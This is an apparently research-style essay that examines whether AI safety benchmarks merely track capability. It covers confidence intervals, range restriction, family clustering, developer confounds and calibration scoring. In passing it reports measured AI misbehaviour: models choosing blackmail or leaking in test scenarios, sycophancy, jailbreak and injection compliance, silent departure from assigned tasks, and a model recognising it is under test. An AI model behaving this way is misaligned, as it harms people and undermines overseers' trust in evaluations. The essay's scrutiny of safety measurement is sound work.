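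The preference for correlations over slopes has some merit, because a slope depends on the benchmark's units. Five points of accuracy on ETHICS are not comparable to five points on a conversation score, and two benchmarks can have different slopes merely because one has more easy questions. But researchers can easily avoid this problem by reporting the correlation, the slope in the benchmark's own units, and the spread together.

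Khoja also cautioned that his argument about low variance usually, but not always, holds, and that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality. For example, if every model scores between 49% and 51% on a test with two possible answers per question, they may all be guessing.

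## How much do the correlations depend on the models tested?

A benchmark's capability correlation can vary greatly depending on which models are tested. On the ambiguous part of BBQ, a test of social bias, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of +30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, the sign changed in the opposite direction, from −31.6% for base models to +28.5% for chat models. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% for base models but only −31.4% for chat models.

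The correlations for other benchmarks barely changed. QuALITY's correlation with capability was 90.5% among base models and 88.8% among chat models. The corresponding figures were −65.6% and −66.8% for sycophancy, and −92.5% and −87.5% for the biosecurity part of WMDP. The preprint says its analysis does not change markedly between the two classes. That is fair for most of the strong correlations but wrong for several of the weak and moderate ones.

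### Choosing the models

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42 argued that a benchmark's correlation with capabilities reflects how AI has progressed so far more than it reflects the benchmark itself. Someone could also lower the correlation artificially by including more models that have had safety training.

Adding models with extra safety training can lower or raise a safety benchmark's capability correlation, depending on how capable those models are. Suppose six models, listed from least to most capable, score 45, 40, 55, 50, 65 and 60 on the benchmark. Their capability correlation is 0.83. Two models with extra safety training are then added, and they score 70 and 75, with the more capable one scoring 75. The correlation falls to −0.21 if these two are the least capable models in the sample, and rises to 0.93 if they are the most capable.

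A benchmark's designer could get a low correlation by adding small models with heavy safety training, while a critic could get a high one by adding large models with the same training. The preprint recommends that designers aim for a low correlation, so unless someone fixes the model sample in advance, the people who choose the models will be those who benefit from a low figure.

shash42 also predicted that tests of weapons knowledge would start to show positive correlations if developers used techniques such as unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model. Refusals can have the same effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and counted a refusal as a wrong answer wherever a question had a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. On the inverted scale, where ignorance counts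 as safety, a strong model that refuses most questions looks very safe.

Adding just a few models that are both highly capable and safe would change the published result. The biosecurity correlation of −0.875 comes from 26 chat models. If a 27th model were both the most capable and the safest on this test, the correlation would weaken to −0.67. With three such models, in the same order on both rankings, it would be −0.35, which is low by the preprint's standard. Neither the benchmark's questions nor the original 26 models would have changed.

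Adam Khoja, speaking for himself, largely accepted the objection. He said an earlier draft of the paper had put more emphasis on the "model class", the mix of techniques used to produce a model, such as training on human feedback, adversarial training or unlearning. He thought the method made most sense when all the models came from the same class, or even the same family. He added that the differences between base and chat models had been smaller and less consistent than the team expected. shash42 liked the idea of separating the classes.

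Analyzing each class separately would prevent the manipulation in the six-model example, because the two models with extra safety training would belong to a different class. But the "chat model" class can include models with different amounts of training in refusing harmful requests. Narrower classes would be more uniform, but each would contain fewer models, and the published samples are already small.

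### How much 26 models can settle

If Ren and colleagues had tested 26 other chat models of the same general kind, they would have found somewhat different correlations by chance alone. The usual way to estimate this sampling error starts by converting the correlation r to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size for every r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For a rank correlation across n independent models, the standard error of its Fisher transform, z, is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.215 for 26 models. An observed correlation of 0.62 gives a z of 0.725. Extending 1.96 standard errors to each side gives an approximate 95% interval for z of 0.304 to 1.146, which converts back to an interval of 0.30 to 0.82 for the correlation.

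Here is the same calculation for some of the preprint's chat-model results, and for its threshold for a low correlation:

| Benchmark | Observed correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| (threshold for "low") | 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.69 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.13 to 0.61 |
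| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.37 |

The interval for Chatbot Arena should be wider still, because some of the 26 models were not available there.

This objection does not threaten the results at either end of the table, because chance could not plausibly turn the correlation for QuALITY into a low one or make the one for sycophancy positive. In the middle, however, 26 models are too few to tell which side of the 40% line a benchmark is on. An observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with no relation at all and with a correlation higher than the one observed for Chatbot Arena. The preprint's tables list correlations to a tenth of a percentage point without confidence intervals, which makes the middle of the ranking look much more certain than it is.

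Other work on benchmarks has similar limits. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, using 15 models. It estimates that a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, which is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. It also cites Perlitz and colleagues' advice to use at least ten models, spread over a range of performance, when estimating how well benchmarks agree. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), most of the intervals for a measure of how consistently different benchmarks rank models were 0.3 to 0.5 wide.

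### Models from the same family

The intervals above assume 26 independent models, but many of the models are closely related. The 26 chat models come from nine families: eight from Qwen 1.5, three each from Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, two each from Llama 3, Gemma, Yi and DeepSeek, and one from DBRX.

Models in a family usually share much of their training data, their design and the developer's approach to safety. If Qwen's safety training had an unusual effect on a benchmark's scores, it would probably affect all eight Qwen models. Testing a ninth would provide some more evidence about how Qwen models change with size, but very little about whether other developers' models behave the same way.

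Counting each of the nine families as one observation would be too pessimistic, since the models in a family differ a lot in capability and each adds some information. The interval around 0.62 would then run from −0.10 to 0.91. If the 26 models were equivalent to 15 independent ones, it would run from 0.14 to 0.86. Nobody knows the right number, and it probably differs between benchmarks, because relatedness matters more for a trait that comes from the developer's training recipe.

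The families are also unevenly spread over the capability range. Four of the six least capable chat models are from Qwen 1.5, and none of the six most capable are. Comparing weak and strong models in this sample therefore partly means comparing Qwen 1.5 with the other families.

Analysts can account for related models by using a cluster bootstrap. In an ordinary bootstrap, they draw models at random from the sample with replacement, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. In a cluster bootstrap, they draw whole families or developers instead, so related models enter or leave together. Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals this way for 53 models from 31 families.

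Whether a study resamples models or developers can affect its conclusion. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm agreed more closely with a jailbreak test than with a test of blackmail and leaking, by a margin of 0.59. The interval for this margin was 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled individual models. It was 0.00 to 1.10 when they resampled the eight developers, which made the evidence for a difference borderline.

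Khoja suggests staying within one model family, which would remove many differences in training. But the largest family in the preprint has only eight chat models, and a correlation of 0.80 across eight models has a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.96. The result would also apply to only one developer's models, and Wang and colleagues found that correlations within a single developer's models are positive for some developers and negative for others.

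### When the models are similarly capable

A correlation also depends on how widely the models differ in capability. Height helps predict who is good at basketball in a school, but it predicts much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Suppose that safety scores rise with capability along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every level of capability. Set the total variance of the safety scores to 1. Capability then accounts for r² of the variance and scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose spread of capability, measured by its standard deviation, is u times the old spread. The variance due to capability shrinks to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of capability's share of the new total:

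r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

| Correlation over the full range | At half the spread | At a quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

A benchmark's correlation of 0.80 across models of all sizes would thus fall to about 0.32 among models that cover a quarter of the range. By the preprint's standard, the benchmark would be prone to safetywashing in the first case but not in the second. Conversely, adding enough very weak and very strong models to double the spread would raise a correlation of 0.50 to 0.76.

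These ratios are realistic. In the preprint's list of capability scores, the more capable half of the chat models has about 47% of the full sample's spread, and the top seven models have about 31%. A benchmark that correlates at 0.80 across all 26 models should correlate at about 0.53 in the top half and 0.38 in the top seven. The last figure is below the 40% threshold, and a sample of only seven models also has a large sampling error.

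The formula is exact only for Pearson correlations and linear relationships, so it is a rough guide for the published rank correlations. It can also mislead if scores bunch near the top of a benchmark's scale, since the line then flattens among the strongest models. But rank correlations also depend on how much the tested models differ in capability, because a little scatter in safety scores can reorder models that are close in capability.

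Someone who tests a new safety benchmark only on the latest frontier models is therefore likely to find a low capability correlation, whatever the benchmark measures. That figure is accurate for those models, since most of the differences in their scores have other causes. But under the formula's assumptions, the slope of the line is the same in the narrow sample as in the wide one, so the next increase in capability will add as many points as before, despite the low correlation. This is a reason to report slopes, in addition to the one nostalgebraist gave.

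Range restriction doesn't explain every low correlation. *PropensityBench* measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes. It found a correlation of about 0.10 with safety propensity and concluded that the two are largely decoupled. It cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the highest-rated models and among the least safe, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which also had a high rating but was much safer. Even if the models tested covered only a quarter of the spread in capability of a wider sample, the correlation in that sample would be just 0.37. They would have to cover about a tenth of the spread to conceal a correlation of 0.70. Sampling error is a bigger worry, since a correlation of 0.10 across 20 independent models would have an interval of −0.37 to 0.53.

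### An audit that kept adding models

Wang and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on how correlations change with the models tested. They audited agent-safety benchmarks to find out whether a developer choosing a model to run as an agent could use one benchmark's score in place of another's, and they added models during the audit.

The audit covers four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark with its official code on up to 22 models from nine organisations. They measured capability with 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA, using the same procedure for every model rather than using developers' published scores.

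Not every model could complete every benchmark. AgentHarm and AgentDojo require a model to use tools, and the audit has usable results for 19 models on AgentHarm and only five on AgentDojo. Eighteen models have results for all three of the other benchmarks.

In July 2026 the sample grew to 41 models from 12 organisations. None of the new models were tested on InjecAgent, AgentHarm or AgentDojo, and only five have usable results for R-Judge. Like the original models, the new models were given the knowledge tests and two other safety tests. One puts a model in fictional scenarios where it can blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The other measures whether a model complies with forbidden requests made using three published jailbreaks.

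Several correlations changed a great deal as the number of models grew. In the table, specificity is the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly labels harmless:

| Correlation between | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
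| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

With 18 models, there was no sign of the trade-off suggested by the result in the first row, where models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to do harm themselves. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from the 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the draws, which is about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce one.

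The new correlation of +0.02 is also uncertain. If the 18 models were independent, its confidence interval would run from −0.46 to +0.49, and removing one organisation at a time gave correlations between −0.22 and +0.39. The larger sample removed the evidence for a trade-off, but it is too small to rule out a moderate one.

The fall in the MMLU correlation from 0.85 to 0.16 is more worrying, because 0.16 is well outside the usual interval. For nine independent models, a correlation of 0.85 has an interval of 0.41 to 0.97. That interval assumes the models are a random draw from some larger population, but researchers test the models they can access and run easily, and several may come from the same developer. Sampling formulas therefore give only a minimum for the uncertainty.

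Some strong correlations with capability were less fragile. R-Judge's official score, which combines several kinds of correct and incorrect answer, correlated with MMLU at +0.76 across 20 models. The correlation stayed between +0.72 and +0.82 when Wang and colleagues left out each organisation's models in turn.

The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks bears most directly on the argument about safetywashing. It was initially −0.44, which suggested that more capable models behaved worse. But it was +0.54 among six models added in a first stage and essentially zero (+0.01) among 13 added in a second. Across all 40 models, it was −0.16.

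The data do not establish that the newer models depart from the earlier pattern. The correlation changed from −0.44 to −0.16, but the interval for that change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues had predicted a combined correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, still included −0.44. A different mix of developers does not seem to fully explain the change. When they drew groups of 21 models from the larger sample with the same mix of developers as the original, the median correlation was −0.17.

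A striking result from a small sample can be expected to shrink somewhat in a follow-up, since it was probably due partly to luck. The larger sample also includes the original 21 models, so it is not an independent test. The change in the jailbreak correlation from +0.08 to +0.34 is equally uncertain, with an interval of −0.14 to +0.69.

Comparing two correlations across the same models gave a more stable result. Across 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaks. This gap of about 1.0 remained large when Wang and colleagues removed any one model or organisation, and it kept its sign in every random subset of ten models they drew. They did not run the customer-service tasks on the newer models, so the size of the gap in the larger sample is unknown. Even so, the evidence that capability helps more with one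 kind of test than the other is much better than the evidence for either correlation alone.

The instability is unlikely to come from having too few questions. When Wang and colleagues resampled the questions in the three main agent benchmarks, the models' rankings barely changed. The test of blackmail and leaking is less reliable, because its two halves agree only moderately.

The audit is also limited because Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results. They recorded their predictions without independent timestamps and describe all their analyses as exploratory. Technical failures also removed some models, and the models that can complete an agent benchmark may differ in other ways from those that cannot.

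### Older and newer models

Desai and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They examined whether benchmarks that claim to test the same property rank models alike. They then checked whether their findings depended on the age of the models by splitting their 53 models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released since. The two groups share no models, so this is a cleaner comparison than adding new models to an old sample.

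They reduced their main results to nine statistics and set a criterion for each, such as being greater than zero. Eight met their criterion in both groups. The exception was the statistic for OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. It was nearly the same in both groups, at −0.38 and −0.36, but with half as many models its interval no longer excluded zero.

One of the eight is relevant to safetywashing. Desai and colleagues calculated the average absolute correlation of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability benchmarks, then subtracted their average absolute correlation with tests of other safety properties. The difference was +0.04 among the older models and +0.06 among the newer ones, so in both periods these safety benchmarks correlated slightly more strongly with capability than with other kinds of safety.

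This shows stability only in the general pattern. Each statistic is an average over many pairs of benchmarks or a comparison between groups of them, so chance errors in individual correlations partly cancel out. The criteria also allow considerable change. The average correlation between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of answering harmless ones went from −0.51 to −0.30, and the result still counted as holding because both intervals were below zero.

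This stability is consistent with the changes that Wang and colleagues found. A claim such as "many safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability" can hold in two separate groups of models even if the correlation for a particular benchmark differs by several tenths between them. The preprint's overall finding is therefore better supported than its classification of any benchmark in the middle of the range.

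The split by date also does not test whether the correlations hold among frontier models alone, because the newer group still covers a wide range of capability, from Falcon 3 1B, a very small model, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

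## Is it capability that moves the safety scores, or something else?

Released models that differ in capability usually differ in many other ways too. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta released it nine months later, trained it on about seven times as much text, and changed the instruction tuning and safety training. Its capability score in the preprint by Ren and colleagues is 4.58, against 1.21 for the older model. If Llama 3 70B does better on a safety benchmark, any of these differences could be the reason.

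Models that differ in capability can also differ in parameters, training data, compute, release date, instruction tuning and safety training, as well as developer if the comparison includes more than one company. A correlation between capability and safety scores cannot, on its own, show whether capability or some of these other factors affect the scores.

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42 suggested that more capable models may score better on safety benchmarks because they have had more safety training. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers presumably had more safety research to draw on. Khoja agreed that nobody should read the correlations as evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection.

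A little algebra shows how this would work. Suppose a safety score depends on both capability and safety training:

safety score = constant + b × capability + c × safety training

If models get, on average, d more units of safety training for each extra unit of capability, a line that predicts safety from capability alone will have this slope:

slope = b + c × d

If capability has no effect (b = 0), each unit of safety training adds 8 points, and each unit of capability comes with half a unit of safety training, then scores rise by 4 points per unit of capability, entirely because of safety training. The correlation can also hide a real effect of capability. If capability instead lowers the score by 4 points per unit, the two effects cancel and the benchmark looks unrelated to capability.

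shash42's explanation has limited room in the 2024 results, because the 26 chat models all came out within about a year. The Qwen 1.5 chat models, released within a few months of one another, cover about four fifths of the sample's range of capability scores by themselves. Gemma 1.1 2B was among the newest models and among the least capable. Most of the spread in capability in that sample comes from size, not date. The explanation is a bigger threat to samples that cover several years of releases.

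### Nine models from three developers

Differences between developers can produce a strong correlation even if capability does nothing. Here are nine invented models:

| Developer | Capability of its three models | Safety score of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 60 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 90 |

Across all nine models, capability and safety scores have a correlation of 0.95, but among models from the same developer, capability makes no difference to the safety score. Developer C has the most capable models, and it also has the best safety training, the most carefully filtered data, or something else that raises its scores.

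The pooled line rises by 9 points per unit of capability. If developer A relied on it, A would expect a model with a capability of 3 to score 18 points more than one with a capability of 1, but both score 30. A critic who relied on it would wrongly tell developer C that its high scores were a by-product of capability, when they came from C's own methods. If the three groups were release years instead of developers, the example would illustrate shash42's point.

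Pooling models from different developers can also hide a real effect. Suppose three developers have three models each, and all of A's models are less capable than B's, which are all less capable than C's. From least to most capable, A's models score 60, 70 and 80 on safety, B's score 50, 60 and 70, and C's score 40, 50 and 60. Within each developer, the more capable models are safer, yet the Spearman correlation between capability and safety across all nine is −0.44.

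### Correlations within real developers

Wang and colleagues looked inside developers in the expanded sample of their audit. Six developers had at least four models with capability scores, and these are the correlations between capability and two safety measures:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (5 models) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic (5 models) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
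| OpenAI (8 models) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Mistral (4 models) | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Google (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 |

The individual rows are weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, and two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction three times out of four. Even OpenAI's +0.59 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.22 to +0.92.

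The within-developer averages are close to the pooled correlations in the same sample, which were −0.16 for blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for jailbreaks. In the nine invented models, a strong pooled correlation vanished within each developer, but here the pooled correlations were already weak. Capability may still improve safety scores at some developers and worsen them at others, which an average near zero would hide. Both measures rise with capability at OpenAI and Anthropic and fall with it at Meta, Google and Mistral, but four to eight models per developer are too few to establish that the developers differ.

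There is better evidence that safety scores differ between developers at a given level of capability. Three models with similar scores on the knowledge tests had very different scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks: 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on safety, subtracted what capability predicted, and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. Among the 33 models from developers with at least three models each, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation for blackmail and leaks and 57% for jailbreaks, after a correction for the number of groups.

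Wang and colleagues warn that these findings do not establish causation. Their knowledge tests may miss the skills an agent needs, so two models with similar scores may not be equally capable. Differences between developers also reflect many choices about data, tuning and release. Still, a developer's practices explain these differences at least as plausibly as capability does.

### Is the capability score a measure of size?

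Some doubts concern the capability score itself. Kearns (2025) argues in a master's thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the usual ways of extracting general ability from benchmark results produce a proxy for model size.

One of these ways is the principal component that Ren and colleagues use. The other is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. It assumes that a few hidden abilities, or factors, produce the scores:

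scores = weights × factors + error

In factor analysis, the error term covers anything specific to one task, such as confusing instructions. Principal components have no such term, so every quirk of a task counts as part of some ability.

Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The logarithm of the number of parameters explained just under half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474). Principal component analysis gave similar results, with the first component always explaining at least 73% of the variance.

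Next, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts each task's score from size alone, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size partly explains why models that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, but three quarters of the average correlation remains.

"Stand-in for size" is thus too strong a description of these results, because more than half of the variation in the dominant factor is unrelated to parameter count. This is unsurprising, since parameter counts ignore training data. In the preprint, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B have almost the same capability score (1.10 and 1.21), although the latter has nearly nine times as many parameters.

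Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that treats size as separate from capabilities. Size influences several capabilities, but an AI model can have more or less of each capability than its size predicts. The capabilities then determine the task scores, with some error. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, because accuracy starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near 100%.

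In this model the dominant factor disappears. Three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion created by size. But the thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, in which the three main factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, not the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Two measures that weigh fit against complexity favoured including size, while the measures of fit alone slightly favoured leaving it out.

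Kearns tested each method by holding out one task at a time, fitting the method to the lower-scoring 80% of models, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

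The number of parameters alone predicted the held-out tasks poorly, which also counts against the idea that the principal components merely measure size. If they did, they should have predicted those tasks about as badly.

The thesis includes no safety benchmarks and makes no causal claims, so it does not show that any capability correlation is wrong. Even a capability score that measured only model size would be useful for some purposes. Making a model larger is one of the main ways to make it more capable, so analysts who controlled for size would also remove much of the variation in capability they want to study. By contrast, differences in developer and safety training can change a safety score without changing capability.

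### What the compute correlation adds

In the 2024 sample, the capability score is much closer to a stand-in for compute than Kearns's dominant factor is to one for size. Its correlation of 0.96 with compute limits how far a benchmark's compute correlation can differ from its capability correlation. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability at r, and capability correlates with compute at 0.96 across the same models, the benchmark's correlation with compute must lie in this range:

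0.96r ± √((1 − 0.96²)(1 − r²))

If a benchmark's capability correlation is 0.80, its compute correlation can range from 0.60 to 0.94. A benchmark with a strong capability correlation was therefore almost certain to have a strong compute correlation too. If the capability correlation is zero, the range is −0.28 to +0.28.

The overlap between capability and compute also makes it impossible to say which of them matters. TruthfulQA correlates with capability at 0.812 and with compute at 0.831. Its partial correlation, which measures the link between two things while holding a third constant, is 0.09 with capability (holding compute constant) and 0.31 with compute (holding capability constant), so compute appears to be the better explanation. But if the compute correlation had been 0.80, the partial correlations would have been 0.26 with capability and 0.13 with compute, and capability would have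 appeared better.

A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the sampling error for so few models. The two published correlations also come from different sets of models, because Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of the 26 chat models.

The compute correlation guards against quirks that two benchmarks may share, such as questions from both leaking into the same training data. But it shares a weakness with the capability correlation. A company that can afford a lot of compute can also afford a large safety team, and its models would then combine high compute with heavy safety training.

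### Base models as a partial control

Chat training cannot explain a correlation among base models, which have not had it. Besides the main benchmarks, Ren and colleagues report results for both classes on written answers to TruthfulQA questions and on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up claims:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 80.4% | 77.7% |
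| MT-Bench | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers that are true and informative | 49.6% | 72.9% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers that are true | 74.7% | 32.8% |
| HaluEval, all parts | 71.6% | 56.7% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 69.2% | 89.1% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 46.5% | 18.4% |

The correlation with capability is nearly the same in both classes of model for GPQA and for QuALITY. Safety training cannot explain why more capable base models score higher on these tests, so shash42's explanation fails for both. Safety training also cannot fully explain the correlation for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which is 69.7% among base models.

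The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, which gets worse with capability by almost the same amount in both classes. This pattern was present before training on human feedback, so it did not begin with more capable models learning better from that training to flatter people.

Jailbreaks show a different pattern, with the correlation shrinking from −79.2% among base models to −31.4% among chat models. The slope formula would predict this if capability makes models more useful to an attacker while safety training has the opposite effect. Other explanations are possible, since a base model hasn't been trained to refuse and a jailbreak therefore has little to overcome.

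Khoja wrote that training on human feedback might be expected to tie truthfulness more closely to capability. The table gives this mixed support, since the correlation rises for answers that are both true and informative but falls for answers that are merely true. If the two classes were independent samples, only the fall would exceed the usual margin of error, and only slightly.

Comparing base models with chat models is only a partial control. Base models still differ in developer, date, data and compute. The step from base to chat combines instruction tuning with safety training, so a change in the correlation could come from either. An effect that all models share also would not show up in a correlation. For example, Ren and colleagues found that calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base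 models, but its correlation with accuracy hardly changed.

Most of the 26 chat models have a base version in the other sample, so the same data could support a better comparison. For each pair, an analyst could subtract the base model's safety score from the chat model's and check whether the difference grows with capability. This would cancel out what the two versions share, including most of their training text and compute.

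### Designs that separate the causes

Developers often release one model family in several sizes. Comparing models within a family holds the developer constant, and usually keeps the release date, training data and methods much the same. Several recent studies have made this comparison, and their results conflict.

*aiXamine* (2026) compares model sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and finds that safety levels off at around 4 billion parameters. It suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no general relation between model size and how often attacks succeed. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were less safe. *SAGE* (2025) also reports no apparent trend with size, but it finds clear differences between families, with Llama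 2 the safest.

A hazard can also grow with model size. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies how alignment training can lead models to depart silently from their assigned task, a hazard that grew with size in most of the model families tested. Between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the gap in faithfulness widened from 12.7 to 44.3 percentage points on safety topics and from 12.5 to 29.9 points on capability topics. The safety gap grew faster than the capability gap in four of the five families.

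The effect of size can reverse between generations of one developer's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more flattery. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Pro's score fell by 0.48 between generations, much more than the gap between the two sizes in either generation. A change in training methods might explain the reversal, but the audit could not confirm that Google had made one.

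Comparing models of different sizes therefore gives no consistent answer about how scale affects safety, even within the same families. Part of the disagreement must come from the different tests. Models in a family may also differ in more than size, because developers sometimes train the small ones to imitate the large ones, or tune them differently.

Researchers can study what safety training contributes by starting from the same model and varying only the training that follows. *aiXamine* compares models that share an architecture but were fine-tuned differently, and finds that they often differ more in safety than models from unrelated developers do. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, two Qwen3 models each had one version tuned to follow instructions and another tuned to reason at length, both built on the same base, and these versions also differed considerably in safety. Capability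 probably doesn't explain all of these differences, although fine-tuning can change capability too.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applies the same extra safety training to large and small models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before this training, the larger models were significantly safer on the two hardest benchmarks. After training on only 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B. Tests of only the original models would have shown safety rising with size, but a small amount of extra training overturned that ranking. The training had much less effect on Qwen than on Llama, and the researchers could not find the reason in what the two developers had published.

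The most informative design varies both model size and safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using either standard DPO or a curriculum that introduces the training examples in stages. It then measured how often each model gave harmful responses to requests unlike those in its training.

With the curriculum, the rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. With standard DPO, it was 1.6 points higher for the smallest model, 13 points higher for the middle one and 29 points higher for the largest, which puts the largest model's rate between 31% and 37%. So the same three starting models show a strong negative relation between size and safety with standard DPO, and hardly any with the curriculum. The experiment used only one random seed and three sizes, but a 29-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

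Nearly all of these training experiments concern refusing harmful requests and resisting attacks, which depend mostly on what the model is willing to do. They provide little evidence about benchmarks such as GPQA and QuALITY, which correlate strongly with capability even among base models.

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers need to keep the safety training fixed and add training that only improves capability. OpenAI's study of o3 used this design to measure how often the model recognised that it was being tested before and after a phase of capability-only training. Running safety benchmarks before and after such a phase would show how many points the added capability brings, because the developer and starting model would also stay the same.

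## How much depends on the way safety is scored?

The same answers from the same models can give a high capability correlation under one scoring rule and a low one under another. Calibration is the clearest example. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 70% of questions right when it is 70% confident.

### Two measures of calibration

Ren and colleagues measured the calibration of chat models on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares each level of confidence with the accuracy of the answers given at that level. With both oriented so that higher is better, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and RMS calibration error at only 20.1%. The corresponding figures were 98.6% and 2.5% for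 base models, and 98.5% and 15.2% for image classifiers.

A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose a model has confidence c in some of its answers, and a share p of them are right. The squared gap is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right, averaged over all confidence levels, is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

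A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have a calibration term of zero, but their refinement terms are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model has a much better Brier score without being any better calibrated. It could even be badly calibrated and still score better, since its Brier score would reach 0.24 only if its confidence were about 51% while it got 90% of its answers right. The preprint's version of the Brier score also counts the probabilities that a model gives to the other answer options, which changes the figures but not the role of accuracy.

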